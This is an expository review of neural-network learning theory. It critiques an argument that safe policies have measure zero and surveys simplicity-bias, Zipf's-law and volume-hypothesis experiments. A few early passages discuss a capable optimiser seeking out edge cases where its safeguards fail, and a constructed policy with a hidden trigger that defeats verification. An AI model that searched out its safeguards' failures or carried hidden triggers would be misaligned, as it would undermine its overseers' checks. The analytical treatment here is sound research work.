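Consider three weights and the loss (w₁² + w₂²)/2. The loss is zero exactly on the line where w₁ = w₂ = 0, which is thin enough to meet the first assumption. Gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the weights according to

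dw₁/dt = −w₁, dw₂/dt = −w₂, dw₃/dt = 0.

After time t, the weights are (w₁e^(−t), w₂e^(−t), w₃), where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are now the starting values. The distance to the line shrinks by a factor of e^t, whatever the starting point. A path that starts at distance 1 is within about 0.01 of the line by t = 4.6 and within 0.00005 by t = 10.

A path that starts away from the line never touches it, so Yao's theorem holds here, but it has no practical consequence. If weights within 0.01 of the line are good enough, every path reaches them in finite time. Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 1 even lands exactly on the line in one step from any starting point.

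In real training, the target is often a thin set of this kind. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) studies networks with smooth units and more weights than data points. If there are n weights and d data points, with one number to predict at each, the weight settings that fit the data perfectly generically form a smooth set of dimension n − d, if any exist. With a million weights and 1,000 data points, this set has 1,000 fewer dimensions than the full weight space.

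Step size can affect which part of the set of minima gradient descent converges to. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with two weights, where the loss is lowest on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The paper calls a minimum stable if gradient descent reaches its neighbourhood on the curve from a set of starting points with positive volume. At a step size of 1/2, gradient descent escapes from an unstable section of the curve and converges to a point on a stable one.

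Although fitting the training data is not the same as being safe, robustly safe networks fill a region with volume, so a path can reach one without hitting a thin set. Yao's argument would be stronger if the safe set were thin and unrelated to the loss, because lowering the loss would then not tend to move a path toward it.

### Worst cases and the author's replies

Yao gives three replies to the objection that networks plainly work. First, catastrophes fill the high-dimensional space of possible inputs, but real data occupy a much thinner set, so ordinary inputs rarely trigger them. Second, many tasks tolerate some errors. Third, training favours stable regions of weight space that do well on the training data, which hides the failures elsewhere but does not remove them.

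The reply about thin data is logically sound, since a property of almost all inputs can be absent from every real one. But the same reasoning applies to trained networks, which are a special selection from all possible networks and so may lack a property that almost all networks have. The reply about masking includes the concession that training is not a random draw. The remaining claim is that networks have no guarantee of stability away from their training data. This warning is reasonable, and adversarial examples support it for many networks, but it rests on evidence about those networks and does not follow from the properties of generic functions.

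In the June paper, Yao also defends the focus on worst cases. He argues that a highly capable system is a powerful optimiser and will seek out the edge cases where its safeguards fail, so good average behaviour provides little reassurance. This matters for small failure sets, because a system that searches for a rare failure may find it. However, the argument doesn't show that a given network has such failures.

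One of the June theorems concerns checking networks in the worst case and does not assume that the function is typical. It shows that verifying the safety of an arbitrary policy on m bits is coNP-complete for error thresholds below 2^−m. This makes it as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true under every assignment, a problem with no known efficient method. Yao adds that practical requirements, such as an error rate of one in a billion, fall in the intractable range. But one in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29, and a computer can then check every input, since there are at most about 540 million. For larger m, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Random tests can still miss rare failures that an adversary could find, so the worst-case difficulty remains.

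Two related theorems have simpler problems. Yao argues that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can fix, but the technique of replacing the policy with one that always gives a safe output fixes every policy. Yao also constructs a policy with a hidden trigger to show that alignment techniques can't make checking easy. But the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would all miss it only about once in a million attempts.

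These papers have received little published discussion. *The Specification Trap* (2025) credits Yao with proving that the set of safe policies has measure zero and that verification is coNP-complete. It argues that the difficulty comes from fixing a specification of human values in advance, but it doesn't examine Yao's proofs, so it adds no independent support for the measure-zero claim.

### The transfer premise

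The claim about Boolean functions comes closest to being correct. Yao first defines expressiveness m as the ability to give any yes/no labels to any m inputs. There are only 2^m ways to label m inputs, but there are 2^(2^m) Boolean functions of m bits. The arithmetic is correct if m is instead a number of bits and only one function is safe. At m = 10, the safe function would then be one of about 10^308.

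Usually more than one function is safe. If answering 1 is harmful on only 10 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, then 2^118 of the 2^128 possible functions are safe, or one in 1,024. In general, the share of safe functions is 2^−k, where k is the number of inputs on which one of the two answers is harmful. For a realistic system k could be very large, so the share could still be tiny.

Counting also gives a stronger version of the July argument, without singularities or corners. Each seven-bit input has a fixed correct answer and seven neighbours, each differing from it by one bit. If we draw a function uniformly at random, the chance that it is right on a given input and all its neighbours is 1/2^8, or 1 in 256. With 100 bits, the chance falls to about 4 × 10^−31. So almost every function fails on, or right next to, almost every input.

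To conclude that a trained network fails in this way, we must assume that it shares the properties of a typical function in the space it could represent. Yao relies on this transfer premise without stating it when moving from what a "randomly chosen network" does to what "any useful universal approximator" must do. The premise doesn't follow from the universal approximation theorem.

The premise doesn't have to be exactly true for the argument to work. Suppose the well-behaved functions have total probability u under a uniform draw, and training makes no function more than k times as likely as the uniform draw does. Then training produces a well-behaved function with probability at most ku. If a well-behaved function is one that gets at least 58 of the 64 unlabelled seven-bit inputs right, u is about 1 in 220 billion. Even if training could make these functions up to a million times as likely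 as a uniform draw does, it would produce one of them with probability at most 1 in 220,000.

A mild preference for simple functions would therefore not defeat the argument. For a network to predict this well at least half the time, training would have to favour some of the accurate functions by a factor of more than 100 billion. A factor that large is possible, because 2^64 functions fit the labels, and a network that arrived at one particular function half the time would be favouring it by a factor of about 10^19. The function would also have to be well-behaved, and simple functions such as parity can be highly sensitive. With only seven bits, researchers can draw random weights millions of times and count which functions come up.

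## How random weights favour simple functions

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues randomly sampled the weights of a small ReLU network for seven-bit functions. They drew between 10 million and 10 billion samples, depending on the weight distribution, and recorded the function each one produced. The share of samples that produce a function f is an estimate of the prior P(f).

A uniform draw gives every function a probability of 2^−128, or about 2.9 × 10^−39. In 10 billion uniform draws, the chance that any two would give the same function is about 1.5 × 10^−19. With random weights, some functions came up repeatedly, and their frequencies covered as many powers of ten as the sample size allowed. A function that comes up twice in 10 billion draws has an estimated probability about 7 × 10^28 times the uniform one, far more than the factor of 100 billion needed for the counting argument not to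 apply to an accurate function.

The frequent functions were also simple, as measured by Lempel–Ziv complexity, a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred before. The function "copy the first bit" corresponds to 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which splits into three words (a single 0, then 63 zeros and a 1, then the remaining ones). For a string of n bits, the complexity is log₂ n times the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards. Since log₂ 128 = 7, "copy the first bit" has complexity 21. The two constant functions get the minimum value of 7, and irregular strings score much higher because they keep producing new words.

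Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Whether the weights came from a bell curve or a uniform distribution, and how widely they were spread, made little difference. The pattern also held for other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often its output changes when one or two input bits flip.

The paper is often cited for its estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. Valle Pérez and colleagues extrapolated this range from the functions they sampled. When they ranked these functions from most to least frequent, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. Extending this formula to the last of the 2^128 functions gives the 39 orders. The experiment could not check the formula much beyond rank 100 million, because a function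 at that rank comes up only about once in 10 billion draws.

### The coding theorem

Algorithmic information theory, the study of description lengths, offers a reason to expect this pattern. Imagine a general-purpose computer that runs a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. Assume that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the computer knows where each one ends. A particular program of length L then comes up with probability 2^−L. A string x whose shortest program has K(x) bits therefore appears with probability at least 2^−K(x). Longer programs can also print x, but Leonid Levin's coding theorem shows that they add at most a constant factor:

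2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+d)

The constant d depends on the computer but not on x. A string with a 20-bit program appears at least about once in a million runs, while a string with no program shorter than 128 bits has a probability of at most 2^(−128+d).

A neural network with random weights is not a general-purpose computer running random programs, so the lower bound does not carry over. A version of the upper bound does, and its derivation is short. Suppose we know the network's architecture and the distribution of its weights, rounded to finite precision. We can then calculate P(f) for every function and assign each one a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. Standard coding theory lets us give f a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program that describes the network, followed by this codeword, is a complete description of f. If describing the network takes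 c bits, then

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and so P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c).

A function that comes up once in a thousand random draws of the weights can be specified with only about ten bits beyond the description of the network. That description is short even for a large network, because it only has to list the layers and explain how to use the weights, but doesn't include the weights themselves.

In experiments, the bound takes the form

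P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

Here K(f) is a measurable substitute such as Lempel–Ziv complexity, and ≲ means the inequality holds approximately. The constant a sets how quickly the upper bound on P(f) falls as complexity rises, and b sets the bound's overall height. Both depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on the function.

This argument shows that complex functions must be rare, but not that simple functions are common. For example, a "network" could have 128 weights, one for each possible input, and output 1 when the corresponding weight is positive. This network is easy to describe and satisfies the bound, yet random weights give every function the same probability, 2^−128. The theory predicts the form a bias will take if there is one but, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, does not prove that any bias exists.

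### Where the bias comes from

Each weight in a network affects many outputs, unlike a weight in a lookup table, which affects one. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies a small network in which the consequences are easy to calculate. Each hidden unit tests a clause such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off". In a random clause, each bit is equally likely to be required on, required off or ignored. The network outputs 1 if at least one clause is true, and a coin toss decides whether to reverse all its outputs.

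With seven bits and 64 hidden units, a given input satisfies a given clause with probability (2/3)^7, or about 6 percent, and satisfies none of the 64 clauses with probability about 2 percent. So before any reversal, the network outputs 0 on only about three of the 128 inputs, while a function drawn uniformly would output 0 on about 64. Random weights therefore commonly produce functions that give nearly all inputs the same output, and these functions are simple because they have short descriptions.

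There are only 65,536 functions of four input bits, and Mingard observed all but 631 of them in 100 million draws. The constant functions came up most often.

Recent theory describes the same effect more generally. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that redundancy in the weights can turn an apparently flat distribution over weights into an uneven one over functions. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) finds that functions that change slowly as the weights change take up more volume in weight space. Noise in the weights tends to leave such a function nearly the same, so a network whose weights move randomly spends more time near it.

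### Why the exponent has to be close to 1

A simple function may be far more likely than a complex one, but there are also far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−aK, their total probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^−aK = 2^((1−a)K).

When a = 1, the two exponentials cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When a is less than 1, the total grows exponentially with K, so almost every draw gives a complex function.

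An idealised calculation shows how much this matters for learning. Suppose there are exactly 2^K functions at each complexity K from 0 to 127, and the target has complexity 20. We draw functions from the prior and keep only those that fit the labels. A wrong function fits m labels by chance with probability about 2^−m, so the target starts to outweigh all the wrong functions together when 2^−m falls below the target's prior probability.

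| Exponent a | Chance that a random draw has complexity below 64 | Labels needed before the target outweighs lucky fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 27 |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | about 35 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10^−10 | about 75 |
| 0 (uniform draw) | 5 × 10^−20 | 128, which is all of them |

With a = 0.5, the simplest function is still more than 10^18 times as likely as under a uniform draw. But 64 labels, half the table, would not be enough to identify a target of complexity 20.

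Mingard and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of the bias in a real network. Earlier studies could not vary it much, so it was hard to rule out that some other property explained the networks' success. The network had ten layers of 40 units with the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that keeps every output between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve and increased its standard deviation σw, in the usual scaling for layer width, from 1 to 8.

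Increasing σw moves a tanh network from an ordered regime to a chaotic one. In the ordered regime, layers tend to bring the signals from similar inputs closer together. In the chaotic regime, each layer amplifies small differences, so two nearly identical inputs can produce unrelated outputs after many layers. The exponent a is about 1 in the ordered regime and falls below 1 in the chaotic one.

The experiment used 100 million random sets of weights for each value of σw. At σw = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as the calculation predicts for a = 1. At σw = 8, nearly all the probability lay on complex functions. There was still a large bias towards simple functions, with the simplest an estimated 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is so low that each of the simplest functions had a probability of only about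 3 × 10^−14.

They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks classified all 64 correctly. For simple targets, the chaotic network made far more mistakes on the other 64 inputs, and it usually learned functions more complex than the target. The ordered network's most common function was usually simpler than the target. For very complex targets, both networks predicted badly. In a related test with 100 labels and 10,000 samples, the chaotic network never found a solution with Lempel–Ziv complexity below about 70, and the ordered network never found one above about 70.

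Similar results hold for images. The experiments used networks with layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs. Raising σw or adding layers, which both push the network further into chaos, increased the error on new images. In random networks with larger σw, any given input was also more likely to have a differently labelled input close to it.

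This experiment is the best evidence that the strength of the bias matters, because the networks had the same architecture and could represent the same functions. It also points to a case in which the transfer premise is true. Mingard shows in the thesis that, in the limit of infinite depth and very large weights, a tanh network gives every labelling of its inputs the same probability, so it would do no better than the uniform learner. The premise fails for ordinary networks because of how people build and initialise them, so an argument that ignores these choices cannot establish the premise.

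### Zipf's law

The formula Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to their ranking is an example of Zipf's law, in which probability is proportional to 1/rank. The law is best known from word counts, where the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common one.

An exponent of a = 1 leads to Zipf's law. If P(f) is about 2^−K and about 2^K functions are at least as simple as f, then the rank of f is about 2^K, so its probability times its rank is roughly constant. Mingard proves that the prior in Levin's theorem also follows Zipf's law, apart from a slowly growing correction.

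In the thesis, Mingard tested whether the law holds for other networks, including fully connected and convolutional networks, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with connections that skip layers), a transformer and a network for graphs. He took small sets of inputs from several data sets, drew 100 million random settings of the weights for each network, and recorded the yes/no label given to every input in the set. With 20 inputs there are about a million possible labellings, so the sample could cover all of them. The probabilities of the labellings followed Zipf's law almost to the last rank, except for the few most likely labellings, whose probabilities varied between networks.

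With 100 inputs there are about 10^30 labellings, so most of the ranking can't be observed directly. But the probabilities must add up to 1, which allows an indirect check on the rest. If probability were proportional to 1/rank^1.1 instead of 1/rank, the observed part of the curve would have to be about seven times as high. Mingard found that the height matched Zipf's law. This is reasonable evidence that the law continues beyond the observed ranks, although a change in slope far down the list could be offset by a change elsewhere.

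Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014) show in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* that Zipf's law arises when a few hidden factors influence many observations at once. The thesis applies this general explanation to networks. In a simple example, the only factor is a number p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each of the 128 output bits is 1 with probability p. Every possible number of ones, from 0 to 128, is then equally likely. Only one string has no ones, so it has probability 1/129. There are about 2.4 × 10^37 strings with 64 ones, and each has probability 3 × 10^−40. The single shared factor therefore makes the probabilities of individual strings span more than 37 orders of magnitude.

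This example also shows why Zipf's law is not enough for good predictions. The procedure ignores the inputs, so it can learn how common the answer 1 is but not which inputs should get it. Zipf's law describes how unevenly a network spreads probability over functions, but predictions depend on which functions get the most probability. Mingard found that architectures rank the functions differently, which can explain why one network suits a task better than another.

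Too flat a distribution does guarantee errors. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 1/rank^α with α below 1, and suppose the ranking is as helpful as possible, with functions in order of how closely they match the target. Mingard proves that, as the number of inputs grows, a learner that draws from this prior and keeps only functions that fit the training labels still has a test error above some fixed level. When the training labels cover a fraction q of all inputs, the minimum error ε satisfies

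log(1/ε − 1) = α log(1/((1 − q)ε) − 1).

With α = 1/2 and half the inputs labelled, this gives ε = 0.29, so the learner gets at least 29 percent of the other inputs wrong. This happens because, although each function close to the target is more likely than each worse one, the number of worse functions grows faster than their probability falls. At α = 1 this minimum error drops to zero, but steeper distributions make many targets too improbable to learn from noisy labels. Mingard found no network whose random weights gave a distribution steeper than Zipf's law.

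### Simple functions can still be rare

The bound is an upper limit on P(f), and some simple functions have probabilities far below it. Parity is an extreme case, since the clause network from Mingard's thesis almost never computes it.

A clause that ignores even one bit accepts inputs of both parities, so every clause must specify all seven bits. The network's 64 hidden units can represent parity only if each tests a different one of 64 such clauses. There are 64! ways to assign the clauses to the units, and each assignment has probability 1/3^448. Random weights therefore produce parity with probability about 2 × 10^−125, some 86 orders of magnitude below its probability under a uniform draw over functions.

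The network is correspondingly bad at predicting parity. Mingard randomly sampled weight settings that fit a set of parity labels, without any penalty on large weights. For parity over six or seven bits, accuracy on the remaining inputs never rose above chance, and for seven bits it got worse as the number of labels increased. Flipping any one bit of an input changes its label, so a learner that expects similar inputs to have similar labels will be wrong about parity.

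Whether parity counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. Its shortest computer program is very short, but its shortest description using clauses has 448 terms, the most that any seven-bit function needs. Translating from one programming language to another adds only a fixed number of bits, which makes little difference for very long strings but can matter a great deal for a string of 128 bits.

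A claim of simplicity bias can also become circular. If we define a function's complexity as log₂(1/P(f)), the likely functions are simple by definition, whatever the probability distribution P. The experiments avoid this circularity because they use Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from data compression and has nothing to do with networks. Even so, a preference for functions that are simple by this measure will not suit every task. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that every learning algorithm relies on assumptions that lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. Mingard and colleagues likewise note that the ordered network, the chaotic network and the uniform learner in their experiment do equally well when averaged over all possible targets.

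### The choice of unit changes the preferred complexity

Most of these results come from networks with ReLU units or with tanh units in the ordered regime. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined random networks with a wider range of designs and found that not all of them are biased towards simple functions.

Each network had two inputs, and its outputs over a grid of points formed a greyscale picture of the function. Complexity was measured as the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture, weighted by the strength of each wave. A function that varies slowly over the grid therefore scores much lower than one that looks like television static. Measures based on polynomials and on Lempel–Ziv compression gave similar results.

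Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at every depth and weight size tested. Part of the reason is that multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Scaling all the weights and biases in a layer therefore stretches the function without making it more irregular. Tanh, sine and bell-shaped units lack this property, and the complexity of the functions their networks computed rose sharply as the weights or the number of layers increased. The effect was strongest with weights larger than people normally use at the start of training.

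Other parts of a network also affect complexity. Connections that let a signal skip a layer reduced it, and multiplying signals together increased it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, removed the effect of weight size. The number of units per layer made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network out of sine waves, with random weights that gave equal strength to all frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless for prediction.

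A bias toward complexity can be an advantage. In one experiment, networks had to add up several whole numbers, find the remainder after dividing by M, and report whether it fell in the lower half of the possible values. A smaller M makes the answer switch more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the training data for every version but predicted new cases well only when M was 10, the easiest setting. Some networks with other units also succeeded with M = 7 and M = 4, once the size of the signals had been tuned to produce more complex functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise concludes that the simplicity bias depends on design choices, especially the type of unit, and that it works well on average but not for every data set.

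Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on ReLU units, skip connections and normalisation partly because these components favour simple functions, which suit most real data. The explanation is plausible, since researchers tend to abandon designs that predict badly, but the experiments don't test it.

### Larger networks and transformers

Estimating P(f) by counting functions works only when the same function comes up more than once. A language model accepts so many inputs that two random settings of its weights would almost never produce the same outputs on all of them. For larger networks, researchers therefore limit the number of inputs or measure something other than P(f).

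Valle Pérez and colleagues studied how a convolutional network with random weights divided 1,000 CIFAR10 images into two classes. They estimated the probability of each division with a formula that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Divisions were more probable when fewer images lay close to an input with a different label. They could check the formula against direct counts only on sets of about ten images, where the two agreed closely.

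The most direct evidence on transformers comes from the Zipf's law measurements in Mingard's thesis, which cover only yes/no answers on at most 100 inputs. Teney and colleagues studied an untrained version of the language model GPT-2. For each of 1,000 random settings of the weights, they gave the model a random first token (a word or piece of a word) and let it continue for 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next one. The sequences were fairly easy to compress, but less so when tanh or sine units replaced the model's usual ones. Compressibility is weaker evidence here than a direct estimate of P(f), because a model that always picks its most likely token can easily get stuck repeating itself.

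Other studies of transformers mostly look at trained models, where it is hard to separate the effects of the random initial weights from those of training. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites findings that transformers favour simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, and that they tend to learn functions whose output rarely changes when a small part of the input does. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), transformers favour functions that depend on only a few input bits so strongly that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which transformers fail to learn. However, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also cites work that found no such bias.

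Researchers also lack an agreed measure of simplicity for models of this size. Compressing the full table of outputs is impossible, and Zhang, Li and colleagues note that description length is hard to estimate for neural networks (*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, 2026). They instead follow a trained network's output along straight lines between data points and measure how complicated a polynomial must be to match it. For image classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers, this measure predicted the gap between training and test accuracy better than several standard ones. But it describes the function only between typical inputs, so a network could score as simple and still behave erratically elsewhere.

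## Whether training keeps the preference for simple functions

The previous section described a bias in untrained networks. This bias counts against the transfer premise only if training preserves it or replaces it with another preference for well-behaved functions. Researchers have tested this by comparing trained networks with random networks that happen to fit the same training data.

### The posterior over functions

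Suppose we draw weights at random, check whether the network gets every training example right, and discard it if it doesn't. The functions computed by the networks we keep have a new probability distribution, called the posterior. For a training set S, it is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

P(f) is the prior, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S.

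The data only rule out functions that don't fit. If two functions both fit and one was a million times as likely as the other under the prior, it still is under the posterior. With a uniform prior, all the functions that fit are equally likely, so the learner's prediction for each remaining input is a coin toss.

Gradient descent can produce a different distribution from the posterior, because its outcome depends on how much of weight space leads to a function rather than how much computes it. For example, a network might have a single weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and fit the data only if that weight is below 0.01 or above 0.9. Sampling the posterior, by drawing weights and discarding those that don't fit, gives a weight in the upper region ten times out of eleven, because that region is ten times as wide. But if the loss peaks at 0.5 and slopes down on both sides, gradient descent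 ends in each region half the time.

### Gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how far apart these two distributions are in practice. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images. They repeated this a million times from different random starts and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images.

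There are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label 100 images, and fewer than one in 10^24 of them has three or fewer errors. Yet the same few tens of labellings made up 90 percent of the probability for both SGD and the posterior. The two probabilities for each labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior. The more probable labellings also tended to have fewer test images close to an input with a different label. Results were broadly similar for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

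The posterior in this comparison is an approximation. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a result about infinitely wide networks. As the layers of a random network become wider, the distribution of its outputs on any fixed set of images approaches a multidimensional bell curve, and standard formulas then give the distribution of the test outputs from the training labels. The layers of the network they trained were fairly wide, at 1,024 units, but the posterior is still that of an infinitely wide network.

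They concluded that the bias of random weights is the main reason networks predict well, and that the training method makes smaller adjustments. With the Adam optimiser, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. That increase matters to an engineer, but it is small compared with the 50 percent error of a uniform draw.

SGD and the posterior agreed much less when the data were noisy. After they randomised 20 percent of the training labels, SGD had a test error of 13.4 percent and the posterior 5.8 percent. The labellings that both methods found accounted for 99.3 percent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 percent of SGD's. So about three quarters of the time, training ended at a function that never appeared in their samples from the posterior. Their explanation is that differences in volume determine the outcome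 of training only when they are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects it, and noisy labels make these differences smaller.

Theory also gives a reason to expect only an approximate match. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a posterior over weights if the noise from its random batches were equally strong in every direction, the same everywhere in weight space, and of the right size. The noise in real training doesn't meet these conditions.

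Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show that training does not sample exactly from the posterior even in a single bowl-shaped valley. If the loss is (w₁² + 4w₂²)/2 and the starting weights are drawn from a standard bell curve, gradient flow shrinks w₁ by a factor of e^t and w₂ by a factor of e^(4t). At t = 1, the distribution of trained weights is about 20 times as wide along w₁ as along w₂. The region where the loss is below a given level is only twice as wide along w₁, so training has concentrated the weights in a thin sliver of that region. Scherlis and Belrose therefore think it "likely false" that real training samples from the posterior, and defend the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a particular valley is proportional to its volume.

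### Guess and check

The volume hypothesis is the claim that networks generalise because, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. An early hint came from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, which reported training the same image network with 13 methods, two of which didn't use gradients. The resulting networks differed in accuracy, but all did far better on new images than a linear model. It seemed unlikely that all the methods shared a special bias, so the shape of the loss function was a more natural explanation.

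The most direct test is to remove the training method. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew weights uniformly at random until they found a network with perfect training accuracy, a procedure they called guess-and-check. On small training sets, networks found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They concluded that neural networks don't need the bias of gradient descent to generalise.

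Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 examples, and collected 2,000 successful networks each from SGD and guess-and-check. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached 83.6 percent test accuracy and guess-and-check reached 82.8 percent. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent.

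Large starting weights produce large scores, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stalls while the examples are still close to the decision boundary. The starting scale doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class gets the highest score.

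Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These already fit the training data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. In this setting, the functions SGD prefers fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data, which contradicts the volume hypothesis. But the random networks already scored 82.8 percent, where a uniformly drawn function would score 50, and SGD moved them even further from a typical function. The result therefore doesn't support the transfer premise.

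The main limitation is that the training sets are small. Random guessing fits n yes-or-no labels with probability 2^−n, or about one in four billion for 32 labels. Random networks do better for large enough n, but the number of draws needed to find one that fits still grows exponentially, and Peleg and Hein could not go beyond 32 examples.

Their results on network size don't match later work. They found that widening the network helped SGD and made little difference to guess-and-check, while adding layers hurt guess-and-check and often SGD as well. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model that represents a network's layers as a product of matrices. It proves that guess-and-check gets worse with width, where gradient descent does better, but improves with depth. There may be no general rule for which kinds of network rely more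 on their training method.

### Measuring volume on larger data sets

Physicists face a similar problem when they estimate how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a given energy. Some arrangements can be too rare to find by random sampling, so physicists use algorithms that sample them more often and then correct for the bias. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied such an algorithm to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among the weights that fit the training points, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it increased with the network's depth.

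In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025, published in a journal in April 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to four tasks, with training sets of between 40 points and 2,500 images and networks of up to about a million weights. They treated the weights like the positions of particles and the loss like energy, and estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test performance. Typical weights with low training loss generally predicted better than those SGD found. This supports the volume hypothesis, although the advantage was smaller in wider networks and faded in one task at a width of 1,000 units.

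Gradient descent can also fail to preserve the bias of random weights and do much worse than a typical solution. In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly long before it predicts well on new data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass instead of a crystal, with training lowering the loss too fast and trapping the network among weights that fit the data but don't generalise. The paper found that typical weights had a larger advantage over trained ones here than in the earlier experiments.

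### The Wang–Landau experiment

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the two sides disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. They tested this on networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of networks in it. Their base model has one convolutional layer, one hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights, giving 2^75,958 possible networks, or about 10^22,866.

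They wanted to know how many of these networks have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. Imagine sorting the networks into boxes, one for each combination. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates the relative number of networks in each box without listing them:

1. Start with some network and assume that every box holds the same number.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and find the box that the new network belongs to.
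3. If the new box has a lower estimated count than the current one, move there. If its estimate is, say, four times as high, move there with probability one quarter.
4. Multiply the estimate for whichever box you are now in by a fixed factor, and go back to step 2.

A walk without these corrections would spend nearly all its time in the fullest boxes. With each visit to a box, the corrections make the walk less likely to return there, until it visits all the boxes about equally often. The estimates must then be roughly proportional to the true counts, because only proportional estimates exactly cancel the effect of some boxes being fuller. The algorithm then repeats with smaller and smaller factors to refine the estimates.

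Pakman and colleagues ran several such walks in parallel, each covering part of the range of accuracies, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. Every step requires testing a network on all 10,000 test images, and the longest run took 645 hours. To save time, they searched only a range of test accuracies about ten percentage points wide, centred on a peak they had found by trial and error.

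The table gives their results for the base model on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures in ten classes. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training examples perfectly. "Gradient descent" uses all the training examples at every step, while SGD uses small batches.

| Data set | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
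| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient descent beat the typical random solution every time, but its lead on MNIST fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The lead also shrank overall for a deeper model and a wider one, although the deeper model's lead on MNIST rose from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600. With more data, the solutions clustered more tightly around the most common accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the bias of the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

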